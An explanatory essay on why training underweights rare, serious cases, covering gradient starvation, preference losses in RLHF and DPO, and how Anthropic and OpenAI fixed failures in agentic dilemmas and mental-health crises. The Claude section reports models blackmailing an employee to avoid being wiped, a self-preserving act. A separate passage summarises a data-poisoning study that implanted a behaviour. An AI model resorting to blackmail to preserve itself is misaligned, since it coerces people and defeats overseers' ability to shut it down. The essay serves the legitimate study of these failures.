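A model can also do badly on rare cases because an easier pattern already fits the rest of the data. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this gradient starvation. In one experiment, the researchers altered photographs of cats and dogs so that brightness indicated which animal was shown. A neural network learned to classify the altered photographs perfectly, including ones it hadn't seen before, but it failed on ordinary photographs because it had not learned to use the whiskers and outlines that were still in the pictures.

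The cause is the shape of the loss. With the negative logarithm that language models and most classifiers use, an example pushes up the model's score for the right answer with a strength of

$$1 - p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to that answer. At a probability of 0.5 the push is 0.5, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. Once brightness alone brings the probability close to 1 for every picture, almost nothing pushes the network to learn about whiskers.

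*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network when two features differ in strength and their learning is linked. It also demonstrates the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training, Adam, and several standard methods against overfitting did not help.

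In another example from the same paper, a network had to tell blond from dark hair in 162,000 photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people were men, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the photographs. The network was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time for blond men. With a penalty that discouraged very confident outputs, accuracy for blond men rose to 83.2% and the average fell to 91.6%. An improvement of 43 percentage points in a group that small adds less than 0.4 points to the average, too little to offset the losses on other photographs, so a developer who looked only at the average would have kept the first network.

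Something similar could happen with serious requests that look like routine ones. Most people who ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller have a headache. A model that responds only to the topic would be right nearly every time, so training would do little to teach it the signs that someone has already taken too many tablets.

Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the easy pattern is as reliable in deployment as in training, ignoring weaker patterns protects the network from overfitting. Gradient starvation becomes harmful when the easy pattern fails in the cases that matter most.

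### When common cases lose their influence

The factor $1-p$ also favours rare cases, because it shifts training towards examples that the model hasn't solved. Suppose that in the earlier example of 10,000 requests with 10 crises, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 on each routine request and 0.1 on each crisis. Then $1-p$ adds up to about 10 across the routine requests and 9 across the crises. The crises supply nearly half of the pressure on the model, even though they make up 0.1% of the examples and every example has the same weight.

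This only works if the model can become nearly certain about the common examples. In ordinary text, there are usually several reasonable next words, so even a perfect model would often give the actual one a probability well below 1. When the model predicts as well as possible, the gradients from different examples cancel on average, but each batch still moves the parameters a little.

A system also needs enough capacity to solve the common cases first. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that had to learn 32 tasks of different frequencies. Each task depends on a set of features, and a feature's value is the task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to the task. A network with room for $N$ features does best, on average, by keeping the $N$ most valuable ones. This is much the same as the knapsack rule, so a rare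 task is left out sooner if it is also complicated.

Huang and colleagues also showed that, during training, the gradient from the common tasks shrinks as the network learns them. In a wide network, this gradient becomes very small, so what the network learns about a rare task survives until the task next appears. A narrow network never fully learns the common tasks, so their updates overwrite the little it has learned about the rare task, and it has to start again each time. Huang and colleagues used Adam for these experiments, and training ten times as long didn't lower the loss further.

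They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with a few invented tasks mixed in. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples of them were rare. At the same overall frequency, models did worse when the examples arrived in bursts of 100 every 100 batches than when they arrived one per batch. This suggests that developers should spread scarce examples evenly through training.

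Huang and colleagues also measured whether updates from ordinary text disturbed the comparison task. In the model with 1 billion parameters, these updates were almost perpendicular to the direction that improved the task, so they did not disturb it. In the model with 20 million parameters, they often overlapped with that direction by chance. Huang and colleagues note that making a task more frequent may be a more efficient way to teach it than using a larger model.

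### Does the share or the number of examples matter?

The biographies suggest that a model can ignore data that makes up a fifth of its training set. A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute seems to point the other way. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues) found that a small and nearly constant number of documents was enough to implant a simple behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more data, so the documents' share of the training data was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

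The two results agree that a model needs a constant number of exposures to each biography when the share of biographies, $r$, is above about 40%. In that range, Gu and colleagues found that the required training time was proportional to $1/r$. Halving the share doubled the time, so the model saw each biography the same number of times before learning it. Below that threshold, the required training time grew exponentially or faster as the share fell, and more training soon became useless in practice.

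The implanted behaviour was probably well above its threshold. It was a single simple pattern that took up hardly any capacity, and every document repeated it, whereas the biographies' share was split among 1.6 million separate facts. Larger models also have lower thresholds. With the exponent of 1.15, a model 20 times as large can learn facts about 32 times as rare, which more than makes up for a share 20 times smaller.

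Whether a model learns from rare data therefore depends heavily on how much there is to learn and how often each part of it recurs. The advice to call an ambulance after an overdose is short and always the same, so a few examples might be enough to teach it. Recognising an overdose in a vague message about feeling sleepy is harder, because the signs vary and each may appear in only a handful of examples. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the constant number holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. The finding does not show that a few hundred good conversations are enough to make a model reliable in a crisis.

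### How far do the results carry over to frontier models?

Most of the experiments on capacity used models with fewer than a billion parameters. Gu and colleagues saw similar thresholds in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but those runs were short, with at most 2 billion tokens and 20,000 biographies. The largest model Huang and colleagues tested had 4 billion parameters. If the exponent of 1.15 held from 70 million parameters to a trillion, which is a very long extrapolation, the threshold frequency would fall by a factor of about 60,000. When Gu and colleagues used a similar relationship to estimate the size of GPT-4 from the facts it could recall, their estimates ranged from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

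Tests show that larger models know rarer facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and correct. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of published works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores. Within a family of similar models, they explained 74% to 94%.

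The scores rose gradually, without the sudden jump that the biographies produced. This is consistent with the threshold theory, because the works on a topic differ in how often they appear in the training data. If each work has its own threshold, then as models get larger, they pass these thresholds one after another and the total score rises smoothly. A developer is therefore unlikely to see a clear warning sign when a model is too small for some of the facts in its data.

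*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested newer models on obscure questions with more than one verified answer. The three strongest models failed to recall any of the answers on only 2.2% to 2.7% of the questions, but recalling all of them was much harder. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so 5% of the time on average, and the best with more than a trillion did so 52% of the time. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters reduced complete failures from 81% to 8.5% and raised complete recall from 1.7% to 32%. The strongest models have evidently learned something about most rare facts, but their knowledge is often partial. This can be dangerous, for example if a model knows only one of two drugs that a patient must not combine with a third.

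Small models also matter to frontier developers. Gu and colleagues warn that tests on a small model can reveal little or nothing about what a larger one would learn from the same dataset. A developer who tested a set of crisis conversations on a small model might see no benefit and drop it, even though the full-sized model would have learned from it. Many products also run on smaller or compressed models because they are cheaper. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites research that lists compression after training as one cause of lost rare knowledge, and evidence that models forget facts during fine-tuning. A model could therefore learn a rare fact in pretraining and lose it before release.

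Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain a frontier model's mistakes in the best-known emergencies, because a model that can recall obscure facts has room for short and common advice. Gradient starvation is harder to rule out, because the theory in *Gradient Starvation* describes networks with more than enough parameters. A larger model could have stored the right advice for an overdose and still miss the signs of one if simpler cues had been enough for nearly all of its training examples. The direct evidence for this comes from image classifiers, though, and chatbots also go through RLHF.

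## Does preference training register how much is at stake?

The usual loss in RLHF uses only which of two responses a person preferred, so it doesn't register how much is at stake. Most people know that a question about an overdose matters more than one about pancakes, but the loss discards that part of their judgement.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The loss comes from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score and assumes that the chance of someone choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between the scores. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the gap is $d = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$ and the probability of the choice is

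$$\sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$L = -\log \sigma(d).$$

The slope of $\sigma(d)$ is $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, so the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dd} = -\frac{\sigma(d)\,(1-\sigma(d))}{\sigma(d)} = -(1-\sigma(d)).$$

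Each comparison therefore pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down with a strength of $1-\sigma(d)$. This is the factor $1-p$ from the previous section, with $p$ as the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice. The push is 0.88 if the model ranks the pair wrongly with a gap of −2, and 0.12 if it ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 2.

Suppose one comparison pairs a friendly reply about holiday plans with a slightly curt one, and another pairs a correct drug dose with one ten times too high. The reward model gives the friendly reply 1.2 and the curt one 0.7. It gives the correct dose −0.3 and the dangerous one −0.8. Both gaps are 0.5, so both comparisons have a loss of 0.47 and the same push, 0.38, to widen the gap.

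The language model then learns from these scores. If both gaps are 3, a friendlier tone on one prompt raises the average reward as much as a safe dose on another. When the model can't do both, the objective doesn't favor the safe dose.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of a score, it uses the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become since the start of training. The loss has the same form, so a comparison about tone still counts as much as one about dose.

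### What can a choice reveal?

A single choice shows only which response someone prefers, but many choices together also show how often people agree. The gap between two responses' Bradley–Terry scores is 0.4 if 60% of people prefer the same one, 2.2 if 90% do, and 4.6 if 99% do. To that extent, agreement measures how strongly people feel. However, most preference datasets have only one comparison for each pair of responses, so a reward model has to estimate the rate of agreement from similar pairs.

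Agreement also depends on how clear the question is. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) consider a version of the model in which the probability is $\sigma(d/q)$, where $q$ is the noise in people's judgements on that prompt. A gap of 1 with a noise of 0.5 and a gap of 10 with a noise of 5 both give $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, so we can infer only the ratio from people's choices. An 88% agreement rate could come from a small but obvious difference in tone, or from a serious difference in medical advice that some annotators found hard to judge.

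Near-unanimous choices also fail to show how much is at stake. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

They also prove that no training method can solve this problem from choices alone. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B gives the better answer to a request for a poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and another about the poem. The developers agree on which answer is better in each case, so they would produce the same dataset. Any method would then return the same model to both, and it would be wrong for one of them.

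The proof matters only if training has to sacrifice some prompts for others. To see whether it does, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these may have had unreliable labels, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

Each choice is also relative to the other response in the pair. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained on these comparisons to score harm can rate a harmless response as unsafe because the other response was even safer.

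### How far can the average fall short?

Choices can mislead even on a single prompt if people disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss with a ratio they call distortion. It is the best average utility that any permitted model could give users, divided by the average utility of the trained model, for the worst possible population of users. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what was achievable.

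They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_a-u_b))$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably choices follow utility. For a user who would pick the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

Because $\sigma$ flattens out, a very strong preference has too little effect on the choices. Suppose 18 of every 100 people who ask about a painkiller take another drug that makes it dangerous. For them, an answer with a warning has a utility of 1 and a shorter answer without one has a utility of 0. The other 82 slightly prefer the shorter answer, which has a utility of 0.1 for them, while the answer with the warning has 0. With $\beta = 4.6$, the 18 choose the answer with the warning 99% of the time and the 82 choose the shorter answer 61% of the time. The shorter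 answer wins 50.4% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher score, although the answer with the warning has more than twice the total utility (18 against 8.2).

If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 2.34 for $\beta = 4.6$, even with an unlimited number of users. One method reaches this limit: Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose responses no other permitted model would beat on average. RLHF and DPO do worse. If the model can move as far as it likes from its starting point, their distortion is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. Developers normally restrict this movement, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. It has no upper limit at all if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws.

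The exponential case is another example of frequent data outweighing rare data. RLHF has to fit one set of scores to all the comparisons. When users disagree, no set fits every comparison, so RLHF fits the common pairs more closely than the rare ones. If nearly every comparison involves a response that the restricted model can hardly ever give, the scores may rank the two responses it can give in the wrong order.

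These are worst cases for carefully constructed populations. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can get when the compared responses come from the starting model, as they often do in practice. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees and found much milder effects. The distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with a method that could serve different groups different coffees. Similarly, a chatbot that knew which users took the second drug could direct its warning to them.

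The cap on utility also limits how bad an outcome can look. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example without a cap, in which 70% of users gain 1 unit from an option and 30% lose $M$ units. If each user chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model, at least 51% of the choices favour the option, so RLHF selects it however large $M$ is. They also show that, under certain assumptions about the data, RLHF weights each user's preferences by the average variance of that user's choices, which gives the least weight to the people who care most. The variance is 0.25 for somebody who chooses at random and about 0.01 for somebody who makes the same choice 99% of the time.

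Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss, which reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% in a simulation. But its guarantee holds only if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. That assumption fails when a small group faces a large harm, and in the 70/30 example the new loss would select the same harmful option.

Distortion measures disagreement between users on one prompt, and the analysis assumes that a model can do its best on every prompt separately. That assumption leaves out the competition between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum describe, so low distortion would not show that training prioritizes getting a drug dose right over getting the tone right.

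### Recording the strength of preference

One obvious remedy is to ask annotators how much better the chosen response is. Meta did so for *Llama 2* (2023), with four ratings from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". It turned the rating into a margin $m$ and subtracted this from the gap:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d - m).$$

With a gap of $d$ and a margin of $m$, the push becomes $1-\sigma(d-m)$, so training continues to widen the gap until it is well above the margin. In the larger of two versions, the margin was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for the lowest rating. At a gap of 0.5, the margin of 3 raises the push from 0.38 to 0.92.

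The margin had a small effect. The reward model's accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, and its average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew. Lambert writes that the most common practice is still to reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected response.

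Even without a margin term in its loss, Llama 2's reward model was far more accurate on strong preferences than on the weakest ones, where it got only 54.5% right. Close comparisons can still take up much of the training, because the gradient stays large when the reward model scores the two responses about equally. These comparisons also became more common as Llama 2 improved, because annotators were more often comparing two good responses.

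Another option is to multiply the loss by the strength, which makes the strength an importance weight. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on the same 7,000 or so pairs, with strengths from 1 to 3. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, and the weighted loss scored 92.7%. On the safety questions, the plain loss scored 90.5%, the margin loss 94.6% and the weighted loss 93.2%.

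*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) avoids numerical ratings by asking which of two preferences is stronger. The reward gap for the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. The two preferences can come from different prompts, so a judge could say that correcting a dose matters more than improving tone. Ordinary comparisons can't express this.

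The experiments compared two training sets. In one, every preference appeared equally often. The other was built by pairing preferences at random and training on the stronger of each pair, so strong preferences appeared more often. The equal version ranked 80% of test pairs correctly, against 71% for both the random version and plain DPO. But it got more weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones, and its responses were worse, beating plain DPO's 58% of the time compared with 62% for the random version. All the strength labels in these experiments came from language models, so they don't show how well people would do the task.

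Whitfill and Slocum asked people to put a price on the difference. Five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took them roughly 6–10% longer than making a plain choice. Training then minimises the squared difference between the gap and the price, so the push on a pair can grow with the price instead of stopping at 1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on the pairs that people valued most and worse on style:

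| Preferred response on held-out pairs | Plain DPO | With prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The first row barely changes, so the weights mainly changed which pairs the model got right, as weights should when a model can't get every pair right.

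Adjusting for uncertainty could work against this. Khorasani and colleagues combined margins with an estimate of each prompt's noise, and divided the loss's input by that estimate. With a correction for length added, the resulting model beat plain DPO in 65% to 68% of comparisons, as judged by a reward model. But the noise estimate tends to be higher on prompts where preliminary models fell short of the margin, which might include a vague message from someone in a crisis. A higher estimate can reduce training's push on a prompt by up to a factor of four.

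Some methods, such as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), get the margin from a reward model instead of from people. If that reward model learned from plain choices, it adds no new information about stakes.

### Does strength of preference track real consequences?

Annotators rate how much better one response is than another, not how much harm the worse one would do. Whitfill and Slocum give an example of a pair where the difference got a high price, 6.34 after they adjusted for each annotator's scale. The better response explains common data structures in programming, and the worse one consists only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", which is useless but wouldn't hurt anyone. A pair whose worse response is a confident, well-written answer with the wrong dose might get a lower price, especially from an annotator who didn't notice the mistake.

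The prices also had few extreme values, and their tails fell off faster than the Bradley–Terry model implies. If a mishandled crisis is thousands of times as harmful as a clumsy sentence, either the data contained hardly any crises or the annotators' prices didn't reflect that difference. A rating from 1 to 3 can't represent such a difference, or even the factor of about 25 that the safer model needed to come out ahead in the earlier example of 10,000 requests.

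People also use these scales differently. In the raw *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, agreement between annotators on direction and strength was 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying ratings and the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. This filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it could also remove the ambiguous cases in which a mistake would be most serious.

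*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports strength ratings for over 40,000 comparisons, collected through two companies. One company's annotators mostly chose "better", while the other's gave ratings closer to a tie. The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the second company's prompts were easier. If the training was the cause, weighting by the ratings would give some prompts more influence because of who labelled them.

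They also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, including harmful and illegal content, so a model can't learn much about the most dangerous requests from the strength ratings. Weighting can't fix this, because a weight only multiplies the loss on examples that are in the dataset.

A weight also can't correct a wrong label. If annotators prefer the friendlier of two answers and overlook that it gives a dangerous dose, a higher weight makes the model learn the mistake faster. The specialist annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* could check facts online, which should help with doses. Developers have also used approval from ordinary users as a reward. That approval has no such check, and someone who has taken an overdose may well prefer the answer that tells them not to worry.

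## What have deployed models shown about rare serious situations?

When a model mishandles a rare, serious situation, its developer has to work out why before trying to fix it. Giving the relevant training examples more weight could help if they counted for too little, but not if there were none or if they showed poor behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described such failures in enough detail for outsiders to try to work out which explanation applies.

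### Claude and ethical dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional scenarios where they worked as agents, acting on their own through tools such as email. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an employee was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee called off the wipe.

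In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. Anthropic's training in good behaviour could have accidentally rewarded such acts, Claude could have picked them up while training on other skills, or the safety training could have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on habits from pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the training meant to make Claude harmless had consisted of chats without tools. That was enough while people mostly chatted with Claude, but it didn't carry over to Claude's work as an agent.

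Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. Part of the evidence is that the model behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. When they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, it misbehaved less in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

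Reinforcement learning also improved behaviour even in a model without any of the new training, which suggests that the rewards weren't causing the problem. But that experiment used only tasks aimed at harmlessness and left out the reinforcement learning that teaches coding and other skills, so it is weaker evidence about the second explanation.

If the cause was a lack of agentic dilemmas in the training data, no weight on them could have fixed the problem. Even with two or three in the data, a very large weight would mostly have taught the model those particular ones.

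Anthropic therefore had to create examples. Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the ones in the tests. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to another model, the assistant had not taken the unethical option. Training on these had surprisingly little effect, reducing the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved from 22% to 15%.

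Next they generated new responses with instructions added to the prompt, for example that the assistant is deeply opposed to deception and thinks carefully about its role. They removed the instructions before training, so the model learned to respond that way without them. The assistant refused to misbehave in both the old and new transcripts, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons in the new ones. In one of the old transcripts, it analysed a boat repair at length and dismissed sabotaging a competitor in little more than a sentence.

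| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, correct behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, correct behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

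Kutasov and colleagues cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the comparisons, with similar results. The difference between 15% and 3% therefore comes from the quality of the responses. Almost tripling the amount of data helped much less.

They also tried selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even worse than checking that the assistant had behaved correctly, probably because the reward model, like Claude, was a poor judge of good behaviour in this setting.

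The last row of the table is the most surprising, because its data worked as well as 28 times as much data that resembled the tests. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Claude has no tools, and nobody threatens to shut it down. One user, who is in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid, asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval, after an earlier automatic response cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests automatic action only for defences that are easy to reverse.

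Its quality came mainly from one step, in which Claude rewrote its draft answers to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Leaving out a similar rewrite of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

So a model can learn to handle a situation that is missing from its data if other examples teach it the right reasoning, and weighting those examples more heavily might help. Anthropic did not test whether weighting its original chats more heavily would have helped, but the 19% figure suggests that ordinary answers, even to well-chosen questions, teach little that carries over to other situations.

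Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. A developer who puts a large weight on the failures found so far could likewise improve a model's test score without otherwise changing the model much.

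Kutasov and colleagues widened the coverage a little with a simpler change. They took existing chats with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools and made the background instructions more varied. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them. The model improved slightly faster on the dilemma tests when it was trained on these chats with reinforcement learning.

The first problem in this case was poor coverage, and the quality of the new examples determined how well they fixed it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover only a few scenarios, such as blackmail and sabotaging research, and that they experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

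### How often do people in crisis use ChatGPT?

Agentic dilemmas were missing from Claude's training because agents were new. People in distress, by contrast, have talked to ChatGPT from early on. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how many:

| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
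| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide counts only users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages includes implicit signs. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the user percentages correspond to about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Australian news outlet The Daily Aus.

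These conversations make up a tiny share of the data, though. If OpenAI had drawn the 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT's final training stage at random from this traffic, about 16 would have contained signs of suicidal thoughts and about 3 signs of psychosis or mania.

Serious cases are hard to find because they are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to medical screening, where even an accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. In a million messages, 100 contain such signs. The classifier finds 90 of them and flags about 1,000 others, so 92% of the flagged messages are false alarms. A developer who gave every flagged message a large weight would mostly be adding weight to ordinary conversations.

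### What was wrong with ChatGPT's responses?

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with empathy and direct people to help. But these safeguards were more reliable in common, short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might give the number of a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intentions, then give a dangerous answer many messages later.

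One would expect this pattern if training had favoured frequent cases, or if the safety examples had been mostly short, which would be a gap in coverage like Claude's. OpenAI doesn't report how long its examples were or how much weight they had. GPT-5's safety reward already penalised severe violations more heavily, so a reward that ignored severity can't fully explain that model's failures.

The gap was clearer for mania. In OpenAI's example, a person who hasn't slept for two nights excitedly says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger, or might take the message as a joke and play along. OpenAI explained that its first safeguards had prioritised acute self-harm. It added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025.

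### What did the targeted training achieve?

For the October update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some of them wrote ideal responses, and others rated the models' responses or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in each kind of conversation, and used them to train the model and measure its progress.

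OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new default model with the August version. The scores are the share of responses that another language model judged to comply with OpenAI's policies:

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
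| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built these tests from deliberately hard cases, mainly conversations that its existing models handled badly, so they do not reflect ordinary traffic. The 27.3% doesn't mean that ChatGPT had mishandled nearly three quarters of conversations with people who were manic or psychotic. Choosing cases this way also favours the next model, because the test contains many of the old model's weaknesses and few of any new ones.

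The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the roughly 90% drop in bad responses in the automated test of delusions, psychosis and mania. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older one, on difficult conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable responses for severe mental-health symptoms, 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, so a comparison with GPT-4o should have made the improvement look larger. The two sets of conversations may have differed, but the choice of test cases probably explains some of the gap.

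OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its guidelines in real traffic became 65% less common for severe symptoms and for suicide, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. It doesn't give the rates themselves. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first would leave ten times as many people with a bad answer.

Even experts don't always agree on what a bad answer is. Two clinicians reached the same verdict on a response 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose that every response has a correct verdict and that each clinician finds it independently with probability $q$. They then agree with probability

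$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

because they are either both right or both wrong. An agreement rate of 74% gives a $q$ of about 0.85, so a single clinician would be wrong about 15% of the time. Asking several clinicians about each response would be a better first step than increasing its weight.

The other results in the addendum are a rough check on whether the targeted work caused the improvement. Scores rose by 65 percentage points for psychosis and mania and by 47 for emotional reliance. No other category in the same set of tests rose by more than 13, and the score for extremism fell slightly. A general improvement in the model would probably have raised scores more evenly. Accuracy on a test of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, which could be a side effect of the update or noise.

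The check can't separate the effect of weight from the effects of OpenAI's other changes. OpenAI added examples, improved the responses in them and defined good behaviour more precisely, which may also have given such conversations a larger share of training. It also began to send some sensitive conversations to safer models and made crisis hotlines easier to reach, which could account for part of the improvement in real traffic. To measure the effect of weight alone, OpenAI would have to train copies of a model on the same examples for the same number of steps, changing only how much each example counts. It has not published such a comparison.

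Poor training coverage was most likely the main problem for psychosis and mania, since OpenAI had concentrated on self-harm and the score was lowest where the company had done the least work. Training examples for suicide had existed for years, so the weight, quality and length of those examples could all have played a part there.

### Did the improvement last?

Much of OpenAI's work in 2026 dealt with risks that can't be seen in a single message. A question about medicine may look harmless until it is read alongside something worrying the user said an hour or a week earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training for such cases. It also describes short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations.

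In long conversations built to be difficult, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to other people. When the signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. These figures are again hard to interpret without starting rates, since a 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90% or from 30% to 45%. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats with and without the notes, which suggests that the extra caution did little harm to routine users.

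OpenAI also tested models in conversations with simulated users, because models had nearly reached the maximum score on some older tests. GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as GPT-5.3 Instant in these conversations, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried GPT-5.5 Instant on real traffic.

Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, provided outside evidence in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations. The newest models did so in 2% to 36%, and they almost never encouraged or assisted suicide.

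Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a crisis as a practical task. Recent models still helped write a story about suicide when the details suggested that it was about the user, and they occasionally helped write farewell letters to the user's family. Stories and letters are among the most common chatbot requests, so models may have learned to respond to the request without learning to recognize the signs of a crisis, much as learning an easy pattern kept models from learning a harder one in the experiments on gradient starvation. But a lack of suitable examples would produce the same failures, and Transluce's tests don't distinguish between the two explanations.

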